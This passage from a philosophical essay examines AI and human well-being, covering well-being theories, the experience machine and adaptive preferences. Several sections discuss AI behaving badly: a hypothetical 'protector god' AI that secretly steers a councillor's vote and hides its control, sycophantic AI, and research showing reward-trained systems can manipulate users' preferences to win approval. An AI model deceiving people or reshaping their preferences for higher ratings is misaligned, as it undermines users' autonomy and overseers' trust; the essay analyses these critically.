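| 323 | An article saying that robots were taking jobs, instead of one calling robots a fad | People rejected an average of 0.38 out of four groups as neighbours, instead of 0.59 |
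| 599 | Rating a humanoid robot, as well as human groups, for roles such as doctor or child's spouse | Ratings of other human groups were 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| 729 | Sharing out bonuses in an imaginary community that included robots | Black workers got $1.29 less than White workers, instead of $4.67 less |
| 583 | Writing about the robot workforce, instead of breakfast or an anxious moment | No overall change in prejudice |
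| 607 | Reading that robots might soon marry people and run for office | Ratings of other human groups were 5.2 points higher on a 100-point scale |

Across the studies, the effect was small (*d* = 0.26). In the experiment with 599 people, it also has a less hopeful possible explanation. A father who has just imagined his daughter marrying a robot may look more kindly on a foreign son-in-law only because the robot would be worse. This can't explain all the results, because in two of the experiments people who had thought about robots also identified more closely with humanity. In one of those two, however, their prejudice was no lower overall.

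Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020) used 12 studies with 31,581 participants and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, in which people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes to immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, this held after adjusting for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work abroad. In the final experiment, participants decided whom a company should lay off. Those who read that the company was automating tasks laid off a larger percentage of immigrants than those who read that it was restructuring departments.

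Jackson and colleagues knew of such evidence and had found some themselves. In their data from 37 countries, the countries that automated fastest over 42 years also saw larger increases in open prejudice, partly because unemployment rose. They suggest that people feel closer to one another when they think of robots as a separate social group, but not when they think of automation as an economic change, such as self-checkouts in a supermarket. This fits the experiments fairly well, since someone had to lose a job in the layoff experiment but not in the imaginary community with robots.

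They also suggest that people may blame immigrants because they don't realise that machines are taking the jobs. Explaining the real cause doesn't seem to help much. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that when the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the threat from automation in three studies, their views on immigration and trade didn't change. *Misattributed blame* (2021) found a similar pattern in a national survey from the 2016 American election, where workers at greater risk of automation were more likely to favour restrictions on immigration and to oppose free trade agreements.

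Later research gives more support to the pessimists. In *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) report eight studies using existing surveys, questionnaires, experiments and fieldwork. People who saw robots as a threat were more anxious about humanity's future and less inclined to help others, mainly people outside their own group. Xu and colleagues argue that a common threat unites people only if they think there are enough resources for everyone and that everyone is suffering together. Robots may not meet either condition, because they compete for jobs and put some workers at much greater risk than others.

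A machine far superior to humans might have a better effect on how people see each other than one that is merely humanlike. In the first experiment in *AI-induced dehumanization*, 195 people watched a video of the same robot either dancing, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance were more willing to replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house workers in tiny capsules and track their every movement (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale). In a second experiment, with 451 people, some were told that the robot had infrared and X-ray vision. Among them the effect reversed, and those who saw the robot dance regarded other people as more human than those who saw it do parkour. Perhaps a machine far beyond us would remind us of what humans have in common. But X-ray vision is not much like superintelligence, and a superintelligence that chatted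 like a friend might not seem alien.

Flattery from AI could also distance people from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI. The AI made them feel understood and validated, support they associated more with close friends and family, and it changed how they approached those relationships. The researchers think such effortless understanding may raise the standard by which people judge one another, and a spouse who has had a hard day will often fall short of that standard.

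### When humility becomes deference

Even if AI did make people humbler, they might put their humility to bad use. On Whitcomb's account, a humble person is more inclined to defer to others who don't share her limitations. An AI with very few limitations would therefore seem to deserve deference on almost everything.

But knowing that one is usually wrong isn't always a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an AI sets the doses of a drug for 1,000 patients and gets 20 of them wrong. A nurse reviews every dose and questions 12 of the wrong ones and 49 of the right ones, so when she disagrees with the AI, she is right only about one time in five. If she trusts the AI and says nothing, all 20 patients will get the wrong dose. If she speaks up, the hospital can correct 12 of those doses by rechecking 61, which is probably worth the effort. She can acknowledge her limitation by asking for a second look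 instead of changing the dose herself.

Deference makes even less sense for decisions that depend partly on what the person wants, such as whether to have a third child, because not wanting what an AI recommends isn't a limitation.

AI would also humble some people more than others. When a supermarket replaces its cashiers with machines, the cashiers learn how little the company needed them, while its shareholders aren't humbled and may get richer. Not everyone has too much pride, either. The theologian Valerie Saiving argued in 1960 that Christian writers who treated pride as the fundamental sin were describing men's temptations, and that women were more often tempted to have too little sense of self. Being outperformed by AI is unlikely to help a woman who has been told for 20 years that she isn't clever.

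People who profit from AI are especially badly placed to recommend it as a lesson in humility. If a supermarket director told cashiers that losing their jobs to machines would teach them humility, he would insult them in a way that the job loss itself did not.

Finally, a good lesson may not be worth the harm it takes to learn it. Serious illness makes some people more compassionate, but that would not justify infecting them. The possible benefits of being humbled may console people if superintelligence arrives, and they could be a reason to respond to it in one way rather than another. But they are a weak reason to build it, especially as people who want to be humbled have safer options, such as looking through a telescope or losing to a chess program they can switch off.

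## Whether it matters how the change feels

Someone who loses to a chess program can switch it off and still feel stupid all evening. Nobody would ban chess programs to prevent that. But if a superintelligence would leave most people feeling useless for decades, that feeling might be a good reason not to build it, even if they lost nothing else.

A feeling of loss could matter for three reasons. It may be bad for the person who has it, it may be evidence that she has lost something, or she may be entitled to have others respect her judgement of her own life. Suppose a housing association lets an AI decide which repairs to do first. Repairs get faster, but 60 of its 300 tenants complain that they feel like entries in a spreadsheet.

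If the association cares only about how unpleasant the feeling is, it needs to consider how strong the feeling is, how long it lasts and how many tenants have it, but not whether their complaint is justified. The association could weigh the distress against the misery of waiting a month for a boiler, or relieve it by hiring a kind receptionist who has no influence over repairs.

If the association treats the feeling as evidence, it should find out whether the tenants have lost anything. Perhaps they used to be able to explain why a leak was urgent, and now they can't. The powerless receptionist wouldn't fix that. Once the association knows the facts, though, the feeling adds no further evidence.

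The strength of this evidence depends on how closely feelings follow real losses. Suppose AI systems have reduced the control that 100 people in every 1,000 have over their lives. If 60 of those 100 feel a loss, and so do 90 of the other 900, then 150 people feel one and 40% of them are right, so their complaints are worth investigating. But if the systems hide their influence so well that only 10 of the 100 notice, then 100 people feel a loss and only 10% of them are right. That is the same as the rate in the whole population, so feeling a loss is no evidence of having suffered one. Feeling content is no evidence of having kept control either, which is one reason users' approval of disempowering conversations proves little.

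A person's entitlement to judge her own life doesn't depend much on how strongly she feels or whether she is right. A Jehovah's Witness's calm refusal of a blood transfusion counts as much as a tearful one, and his doctors will respect it even if they think he is making a fatal mistake. In the same way, a tenant who objects on principle to software ranking his requests has a claim to be heard even if he isn't at all upset. His claim is limited because it mainly concerns his own life. He might reasonably insist on dealing with a person, but he can't insist that the other 299 tenants do too.

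### Three theories of well-being

Few people doubt that misery is bad for the person who feels it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else is bad for her, and so they hold different theories of well-being, which is how good a life is for the person living it.

According to mental-state theories, only a person's experiences matter in themselves. The best known is hedonism, on which the good experiences are pleasures and the bad ones are pains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that, on these theories, winning a Nobel Prize can improve someone's life, but only through effects such as the pleasure it causes.

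Preference theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. She has to get it in fact. If a novelist wants people to read her book after she emigrates, she is better off if they do, even if she never hears about it. (On a variant that the encyclopedia describes, believing that one has got what one wants is enough, but that makes it a mental-state theory.)

Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The lists vary, but they commonly include knowledge, friendship and achievement. Most also include pleasure, and many include autonomy. The table applies the theories to the translator, the subscriber, the job applicant and the engineer.

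| Person | Mental-state theories | Preference theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translator** reduced to correcting punctuation, who minds | Worse off, because she is unhappy | Worse off, because she wanted to translate novels | Worse off in achievement and pleasure |
| **Subscriber** whose assistant hides options from him, who is happy | Better off, unless the hidden options would have made him happier still | Worse off if he wants to run his own life | Worse off in autonomy and knowledge, better off in pleasure |
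| **Applicant** who wrongly thinks nobody read her application | Worse off while she is upset | She got the fair reading she wanted, though she would prefer not to be upset | Worse off in pleasure, and in believing something false |
| **Engineer** who looks up train times | No worse off | No worse off | No worse off |

The subscriber has never been happier, but this only compares him with his own past. If the assistant hid a job he would have loved, even a hedonist can say it harmed him, because he would have enjoyed his life more with that job. So what you don't know can hurt you, even if the harm never feels unpleasant. But a harm might still have to make some difference to a person's experience. To see where the theories disagree, we have to suppose that the hidden options would have made the subscriber no happier.

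A hedonist then has no complaint on his behalf. For a preference theorist, the answer depends on what he cares about, and usually only on the preferences he would keep if well informed. If he learned what the assistant had done, didn't mind, and kept subscribing, she would have no complaint either. An objective-list theorist would still object, but she has to explain how autonomy can be good for a man who understands exactly what he has given up and doesn't want it back. Critics regard this as the main weakness of objective-list theories.

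All three theories count the applicant's misery, so they agree that something bad can happen to a person who has lost nothing. If a harmless superintelligence made a billion people miserable for ten years, that would be a disaster even if they were all wrong to think they had lost something. The theories differ over how to help. To a hedonist, showing the applicant the manager's notes is no better in itself than giving her a sedative or telling her the company cancelled the job. If she wants the truth, or if knowledge is good for her, the notes are better.

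### An AI that hides its control

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes 12 possible futures with advanced AI, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In one, an almost all-knowing and all-powerful "protector god" makes people as happy as it can, but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people approve. The "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

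Suppose a woman has campaigned for five years to get her town a flood barrier. The protector god knows that a storm is coming, so it arranges for an undecided councillor to come across an article about floods the night before the vote. He votes for the barrier, thinking he made up his own mind, and the woman thinks she persuaded him. The barrier then saves the town from the storm.

A hedonist has no objection to the deception itself, and if knowing about a benevolent dictator would bother people even slightly, secrecy is an advantage. But the protector god has to let some people suffer when it could help them, because a world with no plane crashes or childhood cancer would reveal its existence. An open dictator could prevent every crash. A hedonist may therefore prefer the dictator, provided people got used to it, because the suffering that keeps the protector god hidden could easily outweigh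 the pleasure of feeling in control.

For a preference theorist, the answer depends on what people want. The campaigner got the barrier she wanted, but she didn't persuade the council, which she also wanted. She probably cared more about keeping her children from drowning than about either. Many people would mind very much if they learned that an AI had been arranging their victories, though some might be relieved. The AI could predict who would mind, but it couldn't ask anyone without revealing itself.

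An objective-list theorist can point to several losses. The campaign wasn't the achievement the woman thought it was, and any historian who explained the vote would get it wrong. Even people whose decisions the AI never touched would lack some autonomy, because autonomy requires a reasonably accurate picture of one's situation. If the AI changed only one decision in 1,000, the other 999 would be people's own in a fairly ordinary sense, but nobody could tell which they were. The losses may still be worth accepting. Most lists include pleasure, and people have to be alive to enjoy anything on the list, so if the AI had prevented a nuclear war, an objective-list theorist could well be glad it intervened.

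Some objections to the protector god have nothing to do with well-being. Its people would fail Pettit's eyeball test, however confidently they looked one another in the eye. They would also never have had the chance to judge the arrangement. Their feeling of being in control doesn't count as approval, because the world they feel in control of doesn't exist. One generation could vote for a protector god and ask it to erase their memory of the vote, but their children would not have agreed to it.

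### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feelings aren't all that matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. In a later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everybody else can use a machine too, and whoever enters one stays for life and forgets having done so. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because he thought they wanted to do things and not just experience doing them.

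According to the experience machine argument, most people turn down a machine that would give them more pleasure than real life, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. If so, mental-state theories of well-being are false.

The protector god deceives people much less than Nozick's machine does. People living under the protector god write real novels and have real friends, and are wrong mainly about who runs the world. Someone could consistently refuse the machine and accept the protector god, because refusing the machine commits them only to the claim that something besides experience matters.

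For decades philosophers treated the argument as decisive. The philosopher Dan Weijers found 28 scholars who had written that it refuted hedonism or mental-state theories generally. When he put Nozick's 1974 version to 79 people, 84% of them refused the machine. But they often refused for reasons that don't support the argument. About a third of those who refused ignored some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Users in this version leave the machine every two years to choose their next experiences, and 9% of those who refused said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", a reason a hedonist could give.

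Others mentioned their families. One philosopher in a study by Guido Löhr answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Obligations to other people are a good reason to stay out of the machine, but Nozick asked what would be good for the person entering it. Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the story in some such way, compared with 39% of other people, so training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent the mistake.

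### Whether people just prefer what they have

People may also refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave each student either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered a free swap. About half the students must have received the item they would otherwise have liked less, but only about 10% swapped.

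Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's story to test whether this bias explains the refusals. In his vignette, which *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) reproduces in part, a stranger tells you that you have spent your whole life so far in an experience machine because of a mix-up with another customer. You can go back to your real life or stay connected, in which case he will erase your memory of the conversation. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard told some undergraduates nothing about their real life, others that they were really maximum-security prisoners, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

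This removes the bias towards reality but introduces one towards the machine. Weijers tried to avoid both in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). His participants advised a stranger, Boris, on whether to spend the rest of his life in an experience machine or in reality. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in the machine, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He won't remember choosing.

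Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that a person could recommend the machine to Boris and still think reality is good for him, as long as she thinks great pleasure is better. In Rowland's version, Boris will be equally happy whichever life he chooses.

| Story | Participants | Chose or recommended reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
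| Already in the machine, real life in prison | 24 | 13% |
| Already in the machine, real life as a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, who would be happier in the machine | 82 | 45.5% |
| Boris, who would be equally happy in either | 81 | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13% from De Brigard's study, which makes the effect of reversing the story look larger than it was. The participants behind that figure had a good reason to stay in the machine, since the alternative was prison. The Monaco result is better evidence of status quo bias, because half the participants chose to keep their familiar life in the machine over a real life of wealth and success.

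The result from the version that doesn't describe real life is evidence against explaining people's choices by the bias alone. If people cared only about pleasure and familiarity, nearly all of them should have stayed, yet 13 out of 24 left, perhaps because they wanted to live in reality or were curious. With only 24 participants, the true share who would leave could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. If we assume that the bias is equally strong in both directions, we can average this 54% with the 84% who refused Nozick's machine, and estimate that 69% would choose reality without the bias. This estimate is crude because the two stories differ in other ways, but it is still a majority.

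The share favouring the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the first version of Boris's. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to having the stranger already live half his life in the machine. The last change, which makes neither life the status quo, therefore accounts for less than a third of the rise. Weijers thinks people judge more rationally on a stranger's behalf, but they may just apply different standards. For example, a mother may hope her son becomes a dentist even though she wouldn't have given up the theatre to become one herself.

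Rowland's 90% also proves less than it seems to. Participants had no option to say that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 who recommended reality wrote that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in this version. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should recommend it, just as you would accept a free lottery ticket. The result shows that hardly anyone is certain that reality is worthless, but it doesn't show how much people would give up for it.

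Much of the value people place on reality may come from the people in it. In one of Weijers's later experiments, 42% of 140 participants said they should enter a personal machine containing improved versions of their favourite people. When he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68% said they should enter. A hedonist could attribute the higher figure to the loneliness of life outside. But in the first version, 58% chose to stay with their real relatives even though the improved copies would have felt at least as good. Many people seem to want real company, and to lose interest in reality when they can't have it.

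People also seem to mind unearned happiness less than deception. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would enter an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. This suggests people might more readily accept a drug that cheered up the demoted translator than an assistant that convinced her she was still translating novels.

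De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But they know that Second Life is virtual, and the friends they make there are other people, so their example doesn't show that anyone would be content to be fooled.

Status quo bias therefore defeats the claim that Nozick's machine is enough to refute hedonism, though, as Weijers acknowledges, it doesn't show that hedonism is true. The experiments fit the view that most people care about reality but would give it up for enough pleasure. They are evidence only about what people want, which a preference theorist can use directly. An objective-list theorist needs a further argument, because the fact that most people want something doesn't show that everyone should. Most people also want to be rich, and someone who doesn't isn't making a mistake.

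The same bias could affect what people think of the protector god. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed checking for it with a "reversal test", in which people who oppose a change consider whether they would welcome the opposite change. Suppose De Brigard's stranger instead told you that an AI has secretly run the world since 1962, that it has prevented two nuclear wars, and that you may now vote to remove it. Some people who would never have built it might vote to keep it. That could be status quo bias, but they could also reason that removing the AI is more dangerous than never having built it, because nobody alive has any practice at preventing a nuclear war without it.

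### Losses that nobody feels

Whatever these surveys show, a hedonist could insist that a loss nobody ever feels harms nobody. On this view, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel challenged in *Death* (1970), a man whose friends ridicule him behind his back isn't harmed if he never finds out. *Thomas Nagel and His Article on Death* (2018) summarises Nagel's reply that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, and that it isn't bad merely because discovering it would make them unhappy.

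This is a strong point, because the hedonist seems to get the explanation backwards. A woman who learns that her husband has lied to her for 20 years thinks her marriage went wrong 20 years ago, not when she found out.

Nagel also imagined an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. His carers meet all his needs and he minds nothing, yet most people would say something terrible has happened to him. Some people fear that a kind superintelligence might similarly keep people comfortable and childish. A hedonist can reply that the man has missed the richer pleasures of adult life, so his case is weaker evidence against hedonism than betrayal, where the victim's experience needn't change.

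Shelly Kagan describes two businessmen whose lives feel exactly the same to them. One has the love of his family and the respect of his colleagues. The other only thinks he does, because everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Most people think the first man has the better life, and status quo bias can't explain their answer because neither life is the status quo. AI would make this kind of deception much easier, since the second man's admirers could all be chatbots.

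Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that a moral judgement explains it instead, because the first life does more for the world. We can test this by imagining two lives that do others equal good. Two widowers each play cards on Thursdays. One man's friends enjoy his company, while the other man's friends are actors hired by his son. The actors enjoy their wages as much as the real friends enjoy the first man's company. If the first man still seems better off, the reason isn't that he does more good for others.

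Another reply is that people's intuitions about secret betrayal come from ordinary life, where secrets have consequences. For example, friends who secretly mock a man will sooner or later stop inviting him to dinner. Fischer (2009) defends Nagel's conclusion in *Our Stories*. To answer such doubts, he imagines someone who stands ready to stop the victim from ever finding out or feeling any effects. The podcast Mortality Matters accepts that this would make it impossible for the victim to experience the betrayal, but only if the person standing ready were infallible. It also suggests that people who still see a harm may be confusing the betrayal with its usual effects.

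The protector god comes close to being infallible, which no human guard could be. People living under it would be in something like Fischer's example, and their intuitions about it might be just as unreliable, since nobody has ever known a powerful secret that was certain to stay hidden. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the matter for the hedonist, because his conviction that only experience counts also comes from a life in which real losses nearly always hurt.

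Other critics reject the analogy between betrayal and death. *Death does not harm the one who dies* argues that a dead person cannot be harmed because there is nobody left to harm. Even if this is right, it doesn't help defend an AI that hides its control, because the people the AI deceives are alive.

An act can also wrong someone without making her life any worse. If a landlord secretly films his tenant in the shower and destroys the recording before anyone sees it, she may never feel any effect. Even hedonists can say the landlord had no right to do it, provided they don't think all of morality comes down to pleasure and pain. They can say the same about an AI that secretly manages a town council. The protector god's defenders therefore have to explain why people have no right to know who is running their town, even if those people are happy and their lives go as well as they possibly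 could.

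## When feelings about status and freedom are a poor guide

Even people who know that an AI governs them may be poor judges of whether they have lost anything. Suppose a town of 100 residents hands its decisions to an AI, which sets the taxes, plans the roads and runs the schools. Nobody can overrule it, and everyone knows this. At first 70 residents object. Five years later only 10 do, although the arrangement hasn't changed.

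The other 60 may have learned that their fears were exaggerated. But they may also have stopped wanting a say because they couldn't have one, or the AI may have persuaded them to change their minds. The early objections could be misleading too, if some people were only upset at no longer having the highest status.

### Wanting less because one can't have more

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses it in his 1983 book *Sour grapes* to criticise utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't get them, so his indifference hardly justifies keeping them from him, even though doing so would frustrate none of his wants. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

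Elster's main objection to adaptation is that people don't notice it happening. He contrasts it with deliberately changing one's own desires, as the Stoics recommended. People who adapt without noticing usually belittle what they can't have, whereas people who change their desires on purpose try to get more out of what they can have. A resident who now says that council meetings were always a waste of time sounds like the fox in the fable, unlike one who misses the meetings but has joined a choir on the same evening.

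Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry more about people who have learned to expect very little. Sen cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in 40 did. Sen didn't think the widows were that much healthier. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) describes malnourished Indian women who had no reliable clean water but didn't protest until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article about young people who turned down higher education, explains that Sen and Nussbaum therefore consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value.

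The Indian examples show that contented people can be badly off, but not that the residents are. A doctor could have examined the widows, but there is no comparable way to measure how much self-government the residents are missing.

The philosopher Serene Khader, who wrote a book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, warns against treating every adjustment as damage. People who accept bad terms may be making a sensible trade and know what they are giving up. A resident who used to object may still dislike the AI but think good schools are worth it.

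*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell which ones are by how the person appraises them. A man who takes up wheelchair basketball after losing the use of his legs knows why his tastes changed, and he may be glad they did. The test works well for him, but it may fail for people who have adapted more thoroughly, such as someone who has stopped wanting a say in how her town is run and no longer sees why anyone would want one.

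### Approval that the system has produced

The residents can adapt without the AI encouraging them to. But if its makers trained it to win approval, it could also get that approval by changing what the residents approve of.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences were fixed. If preferences can change, a system can earn a higher score either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so she ends up eating fast food without guilt. Her satisfaction is real, but she would have been horrified by this outcome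 when she asked for help.

In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one an AI shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further one at +100. His ratings add up to −100 after one theory, 0 after two and +100 after three. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the highest total by converting him, even if spreading conspiracy theories isn't one of its goals.

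Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once and can't change back. If the person would give higher average ratings after the change than a system could ever earn without it, then a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. The person's initial anger doesn't prevent this, because the system loses approval only once and gains from the change indefinitely. If changing the town's mind lost the system 1,000 points of approval and then gained it two points a day, it would recover the loss in 500 days. Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because some influence works immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today even though it loses the reader's trust later.

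*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same incentive in recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. These systems gain by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the town, residents who want only smooth roads are easier to please than those who want to decide where the roads go. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a process in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. It is then hard to tell where the preferences came from, as it is with laundered money.

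These arguments are about incentives, and Carroll and colleagues worked theirs out with small invented examples. They don't show that any AI has changed the minds of a town's residents. The evidence from Claude is mixed. Users tended to approve of the riskier conversations, but choosing answers by predicted approval didn't make the answers much riskier. Still, we should be cautious about people's approval of an AI trained to win it, just as we would trust a restaurant's five-star reviews less if we learned that it gave reviewers a free dessert.

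Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that people would welcome. If the AI gave Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same. So even a complete record of the residents' ratings wouldn't show whether the AI had educated or manipulated them.

### Grief at losing first place

A member of a men's club might be heartbroken when it admits women, but hardly anyone thinks his grief is a good reason to keep women out. If people grieve because humans are no longer the most capable or powerful beings on Earth, perhaps their grief deserves no more weight than his.

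The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who wanted society to satisfy people's preferences, except antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he also excludes what he calls external preferences when working out what is best for society.

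The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced the term "external preference" in the 1970s for a preference about what other people get, as distinct from a personal preference about what one gets oneself. He argued that counting external preferences lets some people count more than once. Suppose 45 people want a theatre to go to, 40 want a pool to swim in, and 15 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. If everyone's preference counts, the pool wins by 55 to 45, although more people would use the theatre.

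Ng (1999) draws the line slightly differently. If a woman is happy to see her neighbours do well, he would count her happiness but not any further concern she has for them. By the same reasoning, the club member's misery would count, but his wish to keep women out would not count in itself. Ng also thinks that even well-informed preferences can be irrational, as when people pursue biological fitness at the expense of their own welfare. A craving for high rank might be such a preference, since rank probably helped our ancestors leave descendants.

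Whether wanting humans to stay foremost is antisocial depends on who would be worse off as a result. If some machines can suffer, wanting them to have less simply because they are machines is much like the club member's wish. First place is a positional good, but a machine with no interests at all loses nothing by coming second. Wanting to outrank such a machine may be vain, but it does not wrong the machine.

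We also need to know whether equality would satisfy the person who objects. It wouldn't satisfy the club member, because equality is what upset him. But a resident might be quite happy for the AI to have one vote among 101, because she objects only to being under it.

Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* describes a similar wish among people under foreign rule. They may prefer rough treatment by their own people, who recognise them as equals, to kind treatment by outsiders who don't. He thought this desire for recognition was close to the desire for freedom, though not the same. The desire is not malicious. The objecting residents, whom a well-meaning AI governs without needing their agreement, are more like colonial subjects than colonial rulers.

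Excluding every external preference would also exclude preferences that come from good reasons to care about others. Suppose a grandmother objects to the AI because she wants her grandchildren to grow up governing themselves. On Harsanyi's and Dworkin's approach, her wish doesn't count because the grandchildren's own preferences will. But if the grandchildren have never known self-government, they may not miss it. We would then fail to count the loss, because the grandchildren have adapted to it and we have excluded their grandmother's wish.

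### Earlier, later and informed preferences

The town should reject the AI by 70 to 30 if we go by the residents' earlier preferences, but keep it by 90 to 10 if we go by their later ones. Harsanyi would use informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Suppose we could find out exactly why each resident thinks as he does.

| Residents | At first | Five years later | Fully informed |
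|---|---|---|---|
| 15 expected blunders that never happened | Object | Accept | Accept |
| 30 stopped wanting a say because they couldn't have one | Object | Accept | Accept, but would object if they could have a say again |
| 15 believe the AI's false claim that the old council was corrupt | Object | Accept | Object |
| 10 object on principle | Object | Object | Object |
| 30 never minded | Accept | Accept | Accept |
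| **Total objecting** | **70** | **10** | **25, or 55 if they could have a say again** |

The informed verdict depends on the 30 who adapted. They aren't mistaken about anything, so more facts wouldn't bring back their old wish. If we count them as accepting the AI, only 25 residents object and the town keeps it. If we count what they would want if they could have a say again, 55 object and the town removes it. Harsanyi excludes preferences based on self-deception, which might cover the fox, but these residents needn't be deceiving themselves. His definition corrects people's errors but doesn't account for how their wants arose.

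Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI and find problems with all of them. If it served people's initial preferences, it might hold them to wishes they had outgrown. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that served this ambition would push him into a life he would come to hate and then keep him there. If it served people's final preferences, it could gain by changing them. Ordinary chatbot training has a similar problem, because people rate an answer after reading it, and a flattering answer may have influenced the rating. An AI could instead serve the right preferences, but somebody would have to decide which those were.

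They also consider allowing an AI to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences a person could come to have. This protects people very well, but it can forbid almost any action. In the town, the initial objections alone would have stopped the AI from taking over, even if it would have governed superbly.

### Who decides what people would want

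Berlin saw a danger in appealing to what people would want if they knew better. He accepted that it is sometimes right to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But he objected to the claim that their "real" selves have already chosen the goal, so that nobody is coercing them. He called this a "monstrous impersonation". It would let a ruler ignore what people actually want, bully them, and call the result their freedom. Berlin also argued that if freedom means obeying reason, experts can claim authority over anyone who reasons less well.

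Informed preferences could give an AI the same excuse. Harsanyi admits that we can judge what someone else would want if they were informed only from the best information we have, so different observers may reach different answers. The AI in the town probably has the most information, so it would seem the best judge of whether the residents would approve of it if they were informed. It could then answer every complaint by saying that the resident would agree if she knew what it knew.

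Human experts could do something similar. Suppose a regional government decided that the residents were content only because they had adapted to their situation, and removed the AI. To promote self-government, it would be overruling 90 of the 100 residents on how their own town is run. The residents might well end up with more control over their lives, but they would lose some autonomy by having this decision made for them.

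Berlin doesn't take contentment at face value, though. He describes a person who can't get what he wants, trains himself to stop wanting it, and calls this freedom. Berlin compares him to someone who treats a wounded leg by cutting it off. He also says that manipulating people, even for their own benefit, treats them as less than human. On his view, both the AI that shaped the residents' approval and the officials who dismissed it could be failing to respect the residents.

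Harsanyi distinguishes judging that someone is mistaken from forcing her to act differently, which is a sensible way to limit the problem. He would allow coercion only to prevent utterly intolerable harm to the person herself or serious harm to innocent bystanders, but he thinks we may refuse to help people harm themselves. For example, I have no right to force an alcoholic to stop drinking, but I needn't buy him another drink. Similarly, the regional government could stop paying for the AI, or publish the old council's accounts so that the 15 misinformed residents could see that the council wasn't corrupt. If officials suspect that people's approval is unreliable, they have good reason to ask again under better conditions, but not to decide on people's behalf.

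### Better ways of asking

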